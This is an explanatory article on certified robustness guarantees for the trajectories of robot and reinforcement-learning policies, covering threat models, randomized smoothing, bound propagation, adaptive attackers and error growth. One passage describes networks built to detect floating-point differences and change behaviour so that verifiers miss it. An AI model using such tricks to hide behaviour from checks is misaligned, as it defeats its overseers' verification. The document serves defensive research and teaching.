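# Certified robustness guarantees for the trajectories of embodied AI agents: what can be proved and what remains open

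## What would a guarantee about a robot's whole trajectory say?

An embodied agent, such as a robot arm, delivery drone or self-driving car, is a real or simulated machine that repeatedly acts in the world and senses the results. In many current designs, a neural network chooses the actions. A small, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can completely change its output, and since the late 2010s researchers in certified robustness have looked for proofs that rule out such changes. Most of their proofs concern image classifiers, which assign one label to one picture. A trajectory certificate extends the idea to a robot's whole run. It is a proof, or a statistical bound with a stated confidence, that no disturbance or attack within a stated set can make the run violate a stated property.

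### The closed loop

Take a robot arm that has to carry a full cup across a table, past a box that stands in the way. A camera looks down at the table. Ten times a second the arm's computer passes the camera image to a neural network and sends the resulting command to the motors. The network is the arm's policy, the function that turns what the agent observes into an action. Three equations describe the arrangement:

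o_t = P(s_t) + δ_t

a_t = π(o_t)

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)

The state s_t holds the positions and speeds of the arm, cup and box at step t. The camera P turns the state into an image, and δ_t is any noise or attack that changes the image before it reaches the policy. The policy π maps the resulting observation o_t to an action a_t, and f, the physics of the arm and the table, gives the next state. The next image depends on that state, so each action changes what the policy receives afterwards. Engineers call this a closed loop. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and the horizon T is the number of steps. A ten-second carry has a horizon of 100.

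An image classifier has nothing that corresponds to the third equation, because mislabeling one picture doesn't change the next. But if a perturbation at step 20 leaves the robot's cup 3 mm closer to the box than it would have been, the camera image at step 21 shows that shift, even if the attacker has stopped.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys 58 attacks and 61 defences recorded up to August 2026. It lists trajectory-level certification among the open problems because a perturbation that is tiny at every step can still produce a large drift over a long task, and a limit on a single input does not describe that drift. There is no general method yet, but there are partial results, which differ mainly in what they assume.

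### What a certificate has to specify

A trajectory certificate guarantees that for every starting state s_0 in a set S_0, and every sequence of perturbations (δ_0, …, δ_{T−1}) in a set Δ, the trajectory has the property φ. Each certificate depends on the choice of S_0, Δ, T and φ, and two certificates are comparable only if these choices match. Here is an example of the choices for the cup, with invented numbers.

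| Part of the certificate | Example for the cup-carrying arm |
|---|---|
| Policy covered | One trained network with fixed weights |
| Starting states | Cup within 2 cm of a mark on the table, arm at rest |
| Threat model | No camera pixel changes by more than 2/255 of full brightness at any step |
| Property | The cup stays at least 1 cm from the box |
| Horizon | 100 steps |
| Model of the world | The arm's equations of motion, with an error of up to 1 mm per step |
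| Kind of claim | Certain, or true with 99.9% confidence |

The property can take several forms. "No collision" must hold at every step, while "the cup arrives" concerns only the end of the run. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from numerical rewards, often certify a third kind. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) looked for a guarantee that the expected total reward stays above a threshold whatever the attacker does. What such a bound rules out depends on how the reward is defined. If the arm earns 100 points for delivering the cup and loses 10 for touching the box, a guarantee of 80 points does not exclude a collision. The expected value is also an average over runs, so it can stay above the threshold even if a few runs go badly.

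A proof about the cup applies to the world model f, which only approximates a real table, where friction varies and the coffee sloshes. The guarantee carries over to the real arm only if the error allowance in f is wide enough to contain what the arm does, and no analysis of the neural network can establish that.

Even "policy covered" needs care, because the network in the proof and the network on the robot may differ. Most verification tools assume exact real arithmetic, while a processor rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a small example in which 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The paper presents networks that detect such differences in precision or in the order of additions and then change their behaviour. These networks misled every verifier tested. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification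 Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measures how much rounding affects one family of certificates. On three ordinarily trained image classifiers, a search among the certified test images found no false certificate at the usual perturbation sizes. Murray then altered the weights of a digit classifier to magnify rounding errors. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certified images now had a nearby image that the running network classified differently. Rounding therefore looks like a minor gap in the proof for an arm whose owner trained the policy, but a stranger who supplies a policy could use that gap to hide behaviour the proof misses.

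The last entry in the table separates two kinds of claim. Some methods prove that a violation is impossible under the stated assumptions. Others make statistical claims. Some of these draw random samples and conclude that the property holds with, say, 99.9% confidence. Others, such as conformal calibration, use earlier runs to set a threshold that a comparable new run will respect with a chosen probability. A statistical claim can be strong enough to use if the reader knows whether the randomness came from the noise that the defender added, the choice of test runs, or the starting position of the cup.

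### Four threat models

The set Δ, the exact set of perturbations against which the guarantee holds, is where published certificates differ most.

The simplest choice is to require that the size of δ_t not exceed ε at any step t. This suits disturbances that are always present, such as sensor noise. Kumar and colleagues instead set a single budget B for the whole run, so the square root of the sum of all squared perturbation sizes may not exceed B. An attacker can then save the budget for a critical moment, such as when the ball nears the paddle in the video game Pong or, for the arm, when the cup passes the box.

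An attacker who uses ε at each of T steps uses ε√T in total. A whole-run certificate with B = 1 therefore covers every attack limited to 0.1 per step over 100 steps, but over 10,000 steps the per-step limit must fall to 0.01. Conversely, a per-step certificate must reach ε = 1 to cover every attacker with a total budget of 1, since that attacker may use the whole budget in one step. A per-step bound of 0.1 in one paper and a whole-run bound of 1 in another therefore can't be ranked by comparing the two numbers alone.

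A sticker on the box fits neither description well, because it can change a few pixels by any amount while leaving the rest unchanged. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a threat model made for this case. In each camera view, the attacker may replace one connected region with any content, provided the region fits in a square of P × P pixels. The region may move between queries to the policy. The guarantee doesn't cover regions too large for the square, such as a large sticker close to the lens, even if the pattern is harmless.

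Many certificates from control engineering assume that another component estimates the state, such as the cup's position, and that the estimate is never wrong by more than a given amount, say 5 mm in each direction. The policy then acts on a handful of numbers instead of a hundred thousand pixels, which makes the mathematics far easier. But someone has to justify the 5 mm bound, which is the hard part when the camera is under attack.

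A threat model also has to specify what the attacker knows. In a closed loop the natural opponent is adaptive, choosing each perturbation after seeing the states, observations and actions so far. A guarantee that holds with certainty for every sequence in Δ also holds against an adaptive attacker, because the proof already covers whichever sequence the attacker ends up choosing. Adaptivity matters when the defender relies on randomness, because the attacker can react to the random draws of earlier steps. Proofs that treat the noise as independent of the attack must then be corrected.

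### Proof and testing

Engineers usually test a network by attacking it. If a thousand attacked runs of the arm end without a spill, the engineer knows only that those thousand attacks fail. Li (2023) warns in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale* that the search for attacks may have been too weak, and that stronger attacks have repeatedly defeated systems that passed such tests.

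Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show this happening with a single image in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They attacked a small digit classifier with a standard method that follows the network's gradient towards a wrong answer, using 200 steps and 10 random restarts. The network still classified the worst image the attack found as an "eight". An exhaustive search within the same limits then found an image that the network classified as a "two". An attack on the arm has at least as many chances to miss such an image, since the attacker picks a new perturbation at each of 100 steps.

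A proof leaves no such remainder if the method behind it is sound, meaning that it never certifies a false claim. A sound method may still fail to certify some true claims; if it certifies all of them, it is also complete. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound, though Murray calls such a certifier vacuous. So a useful report gives both the argument for soundness and the share of cases certified.

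A verification method that is sound on paper can also be implemented incorrectly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 8 of the 13 tools in this annual contest gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. Among those eight, the number of such failures ranged from 1, for the winner and some others, to 955, for an early prototype. The organisers want tools eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check.

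### Robust and safe

Papers on certification can be misread because "robust" and "safe" have similar everyday meanings. For classifiers, *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) distinguishes a prediction that stays constant over all allowed inputs from one that is also correct. A network that labels every image "cat" always meets the first condition, even when the label is wrong.

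The arm is robust if the attack hardly changes what it does, and safe if what it does remains acceptable. An arm that drives the cup into the box with or without an attack is robust but unsafe. An arm that normally passes the box on the left but passes it on the right under attack may be safe, even though it would not qualify for a certificate of unchanged behaviour. Robustness implies safety only if the behaviour without an attack was safe by a margin at least as large as the permitted change.

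Lu and colleagues make that premise explicit. Their certificate guarantees that every executed action is close to one the policy would have chosen from a partly masked image with the attack removed. To conclude that the robot completes its task, they also assume that every run made of such actions succeeds. The guarantee follows from how the defence is built, but whether the assumption holds depends on the task, the policy and the environment. Kumar and colleagues avoid this assumption by bounding the total reward directly, so individual actions may change as long as the outcome is good enough. For the cup, this is closer to what the owner cares about, if the reward is well chosen.

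### Randomized smoothing

Two methods from image classification recur in nearly all work on trajectories. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier by a vote. Given a picture, it adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, asks the network for a label, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose label A comes up with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that A remains the winner under every perturbation shorter than

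R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the normal quantile, the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. R is the certified radius.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.05, the two quantiles are 1.282 and −1.645, and R = 0.25 × 2.927 = 0.73. In practice, Cohen and colleagues set the runner-up's probability p_B to 1 − p_A, here 0.10, which lowers the radius to 0.64. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel from black to white, or change a thousand pixels by 8 out of 255 brightness levels each.

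The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with the observed vote. With two labels, that classifier divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. If the perturbation has length d, the probability of A under it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Any other classifier with the same vote gives A at least this probability. For p_A = 0.90 and d = 0.64, the bound is almost exactly one half, a tie. The argument does not depend on the network's internals, so smoothing works for networks of any size and appeals to people who work with large robot policies.

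The certificate applies to the noisy vote, so the robot has to run that vote. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, with at most a 0.1% chance of reporting too large a radius, so the guarantee is statistical. Sampling also limits the certified radius to a little under 4σ, even if all 100,000 copies agree. On 2019 hardware, certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. The vote alone, with 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds, which is too slow for an arm that needs a command every 0.1 seconds.

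### Bound propagation

Bound propagation starts from a set of possible inputs and computes, layer by layer, guaranteed limits on every intermediate value in the network. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, stores a lower and an upper limit for each value. In a linear layer with weights W and offsets b, an interval with centre μ and half-width r becomes one with centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The usual next operation, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and the method applies it to both limits.

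A toy policy for the arm shows the procedure. Its two inputs are scaled readings, x_1 for how near the box is and x_2 for how fast the cup approaches it. Its output a is the sideways speed away from the box:

h_1 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2 − 0.1)

h_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 0.5)

a = h_2 − h_1

The readings are 0.6 and 0.4, and each may be wrong by 0.1. The bracket in h_1 has centre 0.1 and half-width 0.2, so it lies in [−0.1, 0.3] and h_1 lies in [0, 0.3]. The bracket in h_2 has centre 0.5 and half-width 0.2, so h_2 lies in [0.3, 0.7]. Subtracting the largest h_1 from the smallest h_2, and the smallest h_1 from the largest h_2, shows that a lies in [0, 0.7].

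The true range is [0.2, 0.6]. The computed interval, [0, 0.7], contains this range but is wider, so it is an over-approximation. It is wider because the calculation combines the smallest h_2 with the largest h_1, although no single pair of readings produces both. If the engineer needs a sideways speed of at least 0.1, the robot meets that requirement, but the computed interval doesn't prove it because it includes speeds below 0.1.

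Splitting the problem into smaller pieces tightens the bounds. Halving the range of each reading gives four smaller boxes, and repeating the calculation on them gives output intervals of [0.1, 0.5] twice, [0.3, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.7]. None goes below 0.1, which proves the property, but the calculation takes four times the work. Doing this splitting systematically is called branch and bound. The strongest tools combine it with linear bound propagation, which tracks how each intermediate value depends on the inputs and so loses less precision at every layer. Ladner and colleagues report that such tools, running on graphics processors, took the top places again in 2026.

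For images, developers usually have to train a network with its later verification in mind. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that all recent leading methods for this training have interval bounds at their core. The 2026 contest included networks trained this way for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When every pixel may change by 2/255 of full brightness, the best network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, against 83.54% on clean images. At 8/255, the best figures were 35.49% certified and 57.19% clean. Gowal and colleagues had reached about 32% certified at 8/255 in 2018, so certified accuracy at that size rose by between three and four percentage points in eight years. Verification is also limited by time. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, the winning tool left about 5% of 60,000 verification questions undecided.

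Both methods bound a network's output for one input. For the arm, such a bound covers the second of the three equations at a single step.

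## Why is a certificate for every camera frame not enough?

For some robots, certifying every camera frame is enough to guarantee a whole run. Suppose the arm can choose among only three moves (left, right and straight ahead), and the same move from the same state always leads to the same next state. An engineer records one run without an attack and certifies, for each of its 100 camera images, that no allowed perturbation changes the chosen move. In a run under attack, the arm starts in the same state as in the recording, so the certificate for step 0 applies and the arm makes the recorded move. That takes it to the recorded state at step 1, where the next certificate applies, and so on to the end. The arm therefore repeats the recorded run even if the attacker applies an allowed perturbation to every image.

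In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) state the condition in terms of certified radii. If every perturbation is smaller than the smallest certified radius along the run, no action changes and the total reward stays the same. The argument only works when the policy chooses from a finite list of moves, because if the policy outputs a speed, an attack will almost always change it slightly.

### Early certificates for single steps

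Researchers began to certify learned policies around 2019, treating each time step separately. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) starts from a Q-network, which estimates each action's Q-value, the total future reward that will follow it. An ordinary policy takes the action with the highest Q-value. The paper's method, CARRL, assumes that the true state lies within ε of the observed one. It uses bound propagation to compute a guaranteed lower bound on each action's Q-value over that range, and takes the action with the highest bound.

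Suppose the network assigns a value of 0.9 to "straight ahead" and 0.7 to "left" for the observed position of the box. If the box may be 5 cm from where it appears, the lower bound for "straight ahead" might fall to 0.1, because of a possible collision, and the lower bound for "left" only to 0.5. CARRL then selects "left" because its lower bound is higher.

CARRL makes this calculation during the run, on whatever the robot observes, so it needs no recording. It proves that the network's value for "left" is at least 0.5 at the true state, wherever in the range that is. But the network's value is only an estimate, which Lütjens and colleagues assume is correct. That assumption failed in their own tests, where a simulated vehicle had to get past a pedestrian. Collisions became rarer as ε grew, but above about 0.1 the reward dropped sharply, because the vehicle ran away from the pedestrian and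 never reached its goal. They explain that the larger range included states far from the training data, where the Q-values were inaccurate. Even a perfect estimate would not be enough, because it assumes that the robot acts optimally from the next step on, and a robot whose observations are still under attack may not.

The proof also didn't cover some of the measured benefit. In a simulation where a cart balances a pole for up to 200 steps, noise of up to 0.25 on every reading cut the average balancing time from 199 steps to 141. CARRL raised it to 180, but with ε = 0.05, so the true state was nearly always outside the range CARRL used.

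*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020), a longer version of the same work, explains why its method changes the decision rule instead of just checking each decision. A certificate can be used to flag a classifier's doubtful label, but a robot must still act when a frame is doubtful. Some wrong actions are much worse than others, and each one affects later observations. The paper describes its use of Q-values as a first step towards including that feedback.

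Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, asked the simpler question of whether the action can change at all. They trained Q-networks on four Atari games, with a penalty whenever their bounds allowed a perturbation to change the preferred action. They then played 50 games of each and counted the frames in which no change of up to 1/255 per pixel could alter the action.

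| Game | Frames with a certified action | Mean score without attack | Mean score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| BankHeist | 98.4% | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% | 44,638 | 44,678 |

An ordinarily trained network had no certified frames in Pong, and the attack lowered its score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. The argument from the start of this section applies to Pong and Freeway, so the scores in those games are proved, but only for the starting conditions that Zhang and colleagues tested. A game that starts differently has different frames, and nobody can list all the possible starts.

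### After the first uncertified frame

The frame certificates prove nothing about the final score in BankHeist, even though 98.4% of its frames are certified, almost as many as in Pong. To see why, suppose that every frame of the arm's recorded run is certified except the one at step 20. At that step, the attacker changes the arm's action from "left" to "straight ahead". The cup is now a centimetre from where it was in the recording, so its position in the next image is different too. The certificates for steps 21 to 99 are still true, but they cover only images within 2/255 per pixel of the recorded ones, and moving the cup by a centimetre changes the pixels along its edge by far more than that. The guarantee therefore ends at the first uncertified frame, however many certified frames follow it.

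In principle, an engineer could check every run that an attacker might cause. If n frames are uncertified and each allows m actions, there are m^n runs to check. (Zhang and colleagues print this as n^m, apparently a slip.) In a 1,000-step BankHeist run with 1.6% of frames uncertified, there are 16 such frames, and two possible actions at each give 65,536 runs. The same calculation for RoadRunner gives 2^525, or about 10^158. Both figures assume that the new runs contain no more uncertified frames than the original. Zhang and colleagues call the search impractical in typical settings.

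A missing certificate doesn't mean the policy is fragile. In RoadRunner, more than half the frames had no certificate, yet the attack did not lower the score. The bounds may have been too loose, or some changes of action may have been harmless. Zhang and colleagues also trained a Pong network directly against attacks, without bounds. It too scored 21 under attack, but none of its frames could be certified.

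### From frames to runs

Suppose each frame of a new 200-frame run has a 0.99 chance of being certifiable, independently of the others. The chance that all the frames are certifiable is then 0.99^200, or about 0.13. Raising that to 0.99 would require a chance of about 0.99995 for each frame.

Real frames are not independent. Wu and colleagues found that the certified radius in Pong rises and falls periodically during play. If 99% of all frames are certified, the share of fully certified runs depends on how the uncertified frames are distributed. It could be as high as 99% if they all fall in a few runs, but it is zero if every run passes through the same weak moment. The periodic pattern in Pong looks more like the second case, so the useful figure for a trajectory guarantee is the share of complete runs in which every frame is certified.

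Randomized smoothing adds another risk, because its certificates are based on random samples and can be false. Suppose each certificate has a 0.001 probability of error. By the union bound, the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent. Over 1,000 steps that sum is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Keeping the sum at 0.001 would require an error probability of 0.000001 at each step.

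Wu and colleagues estimate averages with Hoeffding's inequality, under which the number of samples needed for a given precision grows with the logarithm of one over the error probability. Reducing that probability from 0.001 to 0.000001 only doubles the number of samples. Sampling at every step is the greater computational burden. With the 100,000 noisy copies per image that Cohen and colleagues used, 1,000 frames require 100 million evaluations of the network.

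Sampling can also cause errors during the run. A perturbation just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, and a vote with only 100 copies may then give the wrong move. A smoothed classifier can abstain when the vote is close, but the arm still needs a command.

### An attacker who reacts to the noise

The smoothing proof for a single image does not carry over to a whole run treated as one long input of 100 noisy images, with "the run succeeds" in place of a label. The proof assumes that the noisy inputs with and without an attack follow Gaussian distributions of the same shape, one shifted relative to the other. This is true for a single image because the attacker has to fix the perturbation before the defender draws the noise. In a run, the attacker sees how the robot reacted to the first noisy image before choosing how to perturb the second, so the second perturbation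 can depend on the first image's noise, and the distribution over the whole run need not be a shifted Gaussian.

Kumar and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a two-step run. The true observations are fixed, and the robot adds Gaussian noise to each. The robot's first action reveals something about the first noisy observation, and the attacker uses that information to choose the second perturbation. As a result, the pair of noisy observations no longer follows a shifted Gaussian.

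A version with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Each observation is a single number with true value 0 and noise of standard deviation 1, and the run fails if the two noisy readings have the same sign. Without an attack, it fails half the time. An attacker who has to choose a shift of 0.5 for the second reading in advance gains nothing, because the first reading is still equally likely to be positive or negative. But if the attacker learns the sign of the first reading and shifts the second by 0.5 in the same direction, the run fails with probability Φ(0.5), about 69%. Without that knowledge, the best way to spread the same total budget over both readings gives only 54%. On a graph with the first reading on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical, the adaptive attack moves the right half of the cloud of points up and the left half down, which no single shift of the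 whole cloud can do.

The example invalidates the proof but not necessarily the resulting formula. Kumar and colleagues prove a theorem later in the same paper that covers adaptive attackers. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues describe CROP as limited to attackers who do not adapt in *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*. This limitation matters for the parts of CROP that smooth a whole run at once. Single-frame certificates avoid the problem if the robot draws fresh noise at every step, after the attacker has committed to that step's perturbation.

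### The certified policy and the deployed one

A smoothing certificate covers only the smoothed policy. If the robot does its job badly with the added noise, its owner has to choose between keeping the certificate and removing the noise to improve performance.

In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) simulated four robots that had to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid within 64 steps. Each robot saw a 5 × 5 window of cells and either waited or moved one cell, and all four used the same neural network. Ahmed trained this network in several ways and measured the share of robots that reached their goals. Smoothing with σ = 0.10 cut that share to about 65% for every version, even without an attack. Ahmed therefore deployed the networks without smoothing and used the certified radius only to compare how smooth they were.

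| Training | Mean certified radius (smoothed policy) | Success without attack (deployed policy) | Success under the worst attack (deployed policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.088 | 95.8% | 2.5% |
| Against attacks | 0.139 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Against attacks, then fine-tuned for larger radii on its own runs | 0.141 | 95.0% | 77.5% |
| Copy of an attack-trained policy, trained for larger radii on that policy's runs | 0.207 | 57.5% | 0.8% |

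The policy with the largest certified radius performed worst once deployed. According to Ahmed, this was a closed-loop effect, because the copied policy had learned only from situations that the original policy got into, and its own actions led it into others.

The radii are also small compared with the attacks. Each observation contains 75 numbers, so an attack that can change each number by 0.2 can have a length of 0.2 × √75 = 1.73, about eight times the largest mean radius in the table. Even if Ahmed had deployed the smoothed policies, their certificates would not have covered attacks of this size.

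This is one study on a small grid, with 30 episodes per attack. How much smoothing hurts performance also varies between tasks. Wu and colleagues could use noise with σ up to 1.0 in Freeway, but values between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all the policies they tested in Pong. Anyone who reports a smoothing certificate should therefore also report how well the smoothed policy performs without an attack.

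### Frame certificates as components

Frame certificates are still useful because they establish what the policy might do in a given state under attack, which any proof about a trajectory requires. Such a proof must also track how those possible actions affect later states.

CROP does this for policies with a finite list of actions. Wu and colleagues average each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation, rescale the averages to lie between 0 and 1, and use them in the smoothing formula in place of probabilities. Comparing the best action with the second-best gives the radius below which the action can't change. Comparing the best action with the third-best gives a larger radius, below which only the top two actions are possible.

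For the arm, suppose the rescaled values are 0.8 for "left", 0.6 for "straight ahead" and 0.2 for "right", with σ = 0.5. The radii are

(0.5/2) · (Φ⁻¹(0.8) − Φ⁻¹(0.6)) = 0.15

(0.5/2) · (Φ⁻¹(0.8) − Φ⁻¹(0.2)) = 0.42

A perturbation of length 0.1 leaves only "left". One of length 0.3 might produce "left" or "straight ahead", but "right" remains impossible.

When more than one action is possible, CROP tries each one in a simulator and computes new radii for the states that follow. This produces a tree of runs, and the lowest total reward in the tree is a guaranteed minimum. An uncertified frame no longer ends the guarantee, because the states after it have their own certificates. CROP then raises the perturbation size to the next value at which another action becomes possible, and extends the tree.

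For many perturbation sizes, the guaranteed minimum reward equalled the reward that Wu and colleagues measured under an actual attack, so no better bound was possible at those sizes. In Pong, however, they obtained a guarantee above zero only with little noise and small perturbations. The tree can also grow exponentially, although they prune it and reuse results for repeated states. The method needs a deterministic simulator, and each tree covers one starting state.

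Much of the later work instead certifies bounds on the reward of the whole run. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends these bounds from the average reward to a measure that also penalises variation between runs.

CROP is not enough for the arm with the cup, because the cup may start anywhere within 2 cm of the mark and the arm's speed can take any value, which leaves no finite tree to search. An engineer has to bound the policy's actions over a whole region of states, rather than certify the frames of one run. The model f then gives the region that the arm can reach at the next step, and the engineer has to bound the policy's actions there too. Whether this can continue for 100 steps depends on how fast the region grows.

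## How do small errors grow over a long task?

Compare two runs of the arm that start in the same state, one without an attack and one in which an attacker alters every camera image. Let e_t be the distance between their states at step t. One step of the closed loop turns this difference into a new one at most L times as large, and the attack at that step adds a fresh error of at most c. Hence

e_{t+1} ≤ L e_t + c.

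Starting from e_0 = 0 and applying the inequality t times gives

e_t ≤ c (1 + L + L² + … + L^{t−1}) = c (L^t − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply ct if L = 1. The factor L is the closed loop's Lipschitz constant, the most by which one step can stretch the distance between any two states. With c = 1 mm, the bound depends on L as follows.

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
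| 1.05 | 1.3 cm | 21 cm | 2.6 m |
| 1 | 1 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm |
| 0.95 | 0.8 cm | 1.8 cm | 2.0 cm |

In the last row, the bound never exceeds c/(1 − L) = 2 cm, however long the task. In the first row, the bound soon becomes too large to be useful, and a better defence against single perturbations barely helps. Halving c delays a large deviation by only about 14 steps, because 1.05^14 is roughly 2. To keep the cup within 1 cm of its undisturbed path for 100 steps, c would have to fall to 0.004 mm.

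The policy affects L as much as the physics does. Suppose the arm moves by exactly the commanded amount, and the policy corrects 10% of any deviation at each step. The closed loop then multiplies deviations by 0.9. A policy that instead adds 10% to any deviation multiplies them by 1.1. Both policies are equally sensitive to their input, so an engineer who knows only the sensitivity has to assume 1.1.

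### Stability

Control engineers call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance die out. A system is exponentially stable around a resting state s* if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

‖s_t − s*‖ ≤ C ρ^t ‖s_0 − s*‖.

A moving arm has no resting state to return to, so a trajectory certificate needs a comparison between two runs. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use a property called exponential incremental input-to-state stability. It requires that, for any two starting states and any two sequences of actions,

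‖s_t − s'_t‖ ≤ C ρ^t ‖s_0 − s'_0‖ + C Σ_{k=0}^{t−1} ρ^{t−1−k} ‖a_k − a'_k‖.

The first term is the initial difference, which fades. The second adds up the differences in action, giving less weight to older ones. If the runs start in the same state and their actions never differ by more than η, their states never differ by more than Cη/(1 − ρ), for any horizon. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the general definition for discrete time. This definition replaces the exponential with any function that decays to zero, and the sum with any increasing function of the difference in actions that is zero when the difference is zero.

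Open-loop stability is the definition applied to the physics alone, where both runs play back fixed lists of commands. Closed-loop stability is the definition applied to the physics together with a policy, and a_k is then whatever an attack or error adds to the policy's action. Neither kind of stability implies the other.

The constant C allows a difference to grow for a while before it shrinks, which the simple recursion does not. A matrix from the proof by Simchowitz and colleagues shows why this matters. With their parameter μ set to 1/4, the state has two coordinates that change according to

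x_{t+1} = 1.25 x_t + 0.375 y_t

y_{t+1} = −0.375 x_t + 0.5 y_t

A difference of 1 mm in x grows to 1.3 mm after one step and almost 2 mm after six. But a larger x pushes y down, and y then pulls x back, so the difference falls below 1 mm at step 19 and is 0.04 mm at step 50. The system is stable, and the definition holds with C = 12 and ρ = 0.9. But a single step can multiply some differences by 1.33, so the recursion uses L = 1.33, and its bound for the same 1 mm difference is more than a kilometre after 50 steps.

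A Lipschitz constant above 1 therefore doesn't show that errors grow. An engineer can look at several steps together (this system shrinks every difference over 23 steps) or choose a measure of distance in which every single step shrinks differences. *ContractionPPO* (2026) uses the second method for a four-legged robot. It trains a policy and a measure of distance together, and proves that if each step contracts in that measure, the system is incrementally exponentially stable under bounded disturbances.

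In many robots, the neural network policy sends a target position, and a fast conventional controller drives the joints towards it. This controller provides part of the robot's stability. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) builds its theory on such controllers and requires stability only near the intended path. The certificate in *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026) combines a contraction rate below 1 with a limit on how far a changed command moves the robot. Both are assumptions about the controller and the robot, and somebody has to check them for each robot.

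The controller's settings also affect how errors grow. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses a common type of controller that acts like a spring and a damper. Its bounds on failure are tightest for soft, strongly damped settings and loosest for stiff, weakly damped ones. Because the controller can amplify or damp the policy's errors, ranking settings by the policy's error on held-out data can give the wrong order.

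### Learning from a stable expert

Errors also grow without an attacker. Many robot policies are trained by behaviour cloning, in which an expert, often a person with a remote control, performs the task many times and a network learns to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded state. The network always makes small errors. These take the robot into states that no demonstration contains, where it may make larger ones. Researchers call this compounding error.

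Simchowitz and colleagues showed that errors can grow exponentially with the length of a task even when conditions look favourable. In their setting, the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the physics is exponentially incrementally stable, both in open loop and in closed loop with the expert. The learning algorithm receives a fixed set of demonstrations, with no model of the physics and no trials on the robot. They constructed a family of such tasks in which an algorithm can reduce the error on the expert's own states to some small ε. Yet for any algorithm that returns smooth, deterministic policies, at least one task in the family leads to an execution error of order 1.05^T · ε over T steps, a factor of about 130 for T = 100. The growth stops only at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is.

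The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. With μ = 1/4 again, and with actions a_x and a_y added to the two coordinates, they are:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.25x + 0.375y + a_x | −0.9375x + 0.375y + a_x |
| Next y | −0.375x + 0.5y + a_y | 0.5y + a_y |
| Expert's a_x | −1.25x − 0.375y | 0.9375x − 0.375y |
| Expert's a_y | 0.375x | 0 |

Each expert sets x to zero in one step and halves y. In this part of the state space, every demonstration starts with x = 0, so x stays at zero and both experts take the same actions, a_x = −0.375y and a_y = 0. The demonstrations therefore contain no information about how to correct an error in x, which is where the experts differ.

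The imitator copies a_x = −0.375y, but its policy must also include some response to x. Close to zero, a smooth policy is almost linear, so this response is approximately kx for some number k. The next x is then (1.25 + k)x in system 1 and (−0.9375 + k)x in system 2. Errors shrink only if k is between −2.25 and −0.25 in system 1 and between −0.0625 and 1.9375 in system 2, so no single k works for both. The best compromise, k ≈ −0.16, multiplies the size of the error by about 1.09 at every step in either system.

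Both systems would be stable if no action were taken. But System 1 is stable only because y pulls x back, and the copied action −0.375y cancels that pull.

The first error in x comes from another part of the state space, where half of the demonstrations start. There the expert's action follows a complicated function that brings the robot to exactly x = 0. The imitator learns this function only approximately, so it brings the robot to a small nonzero x, which then grows.

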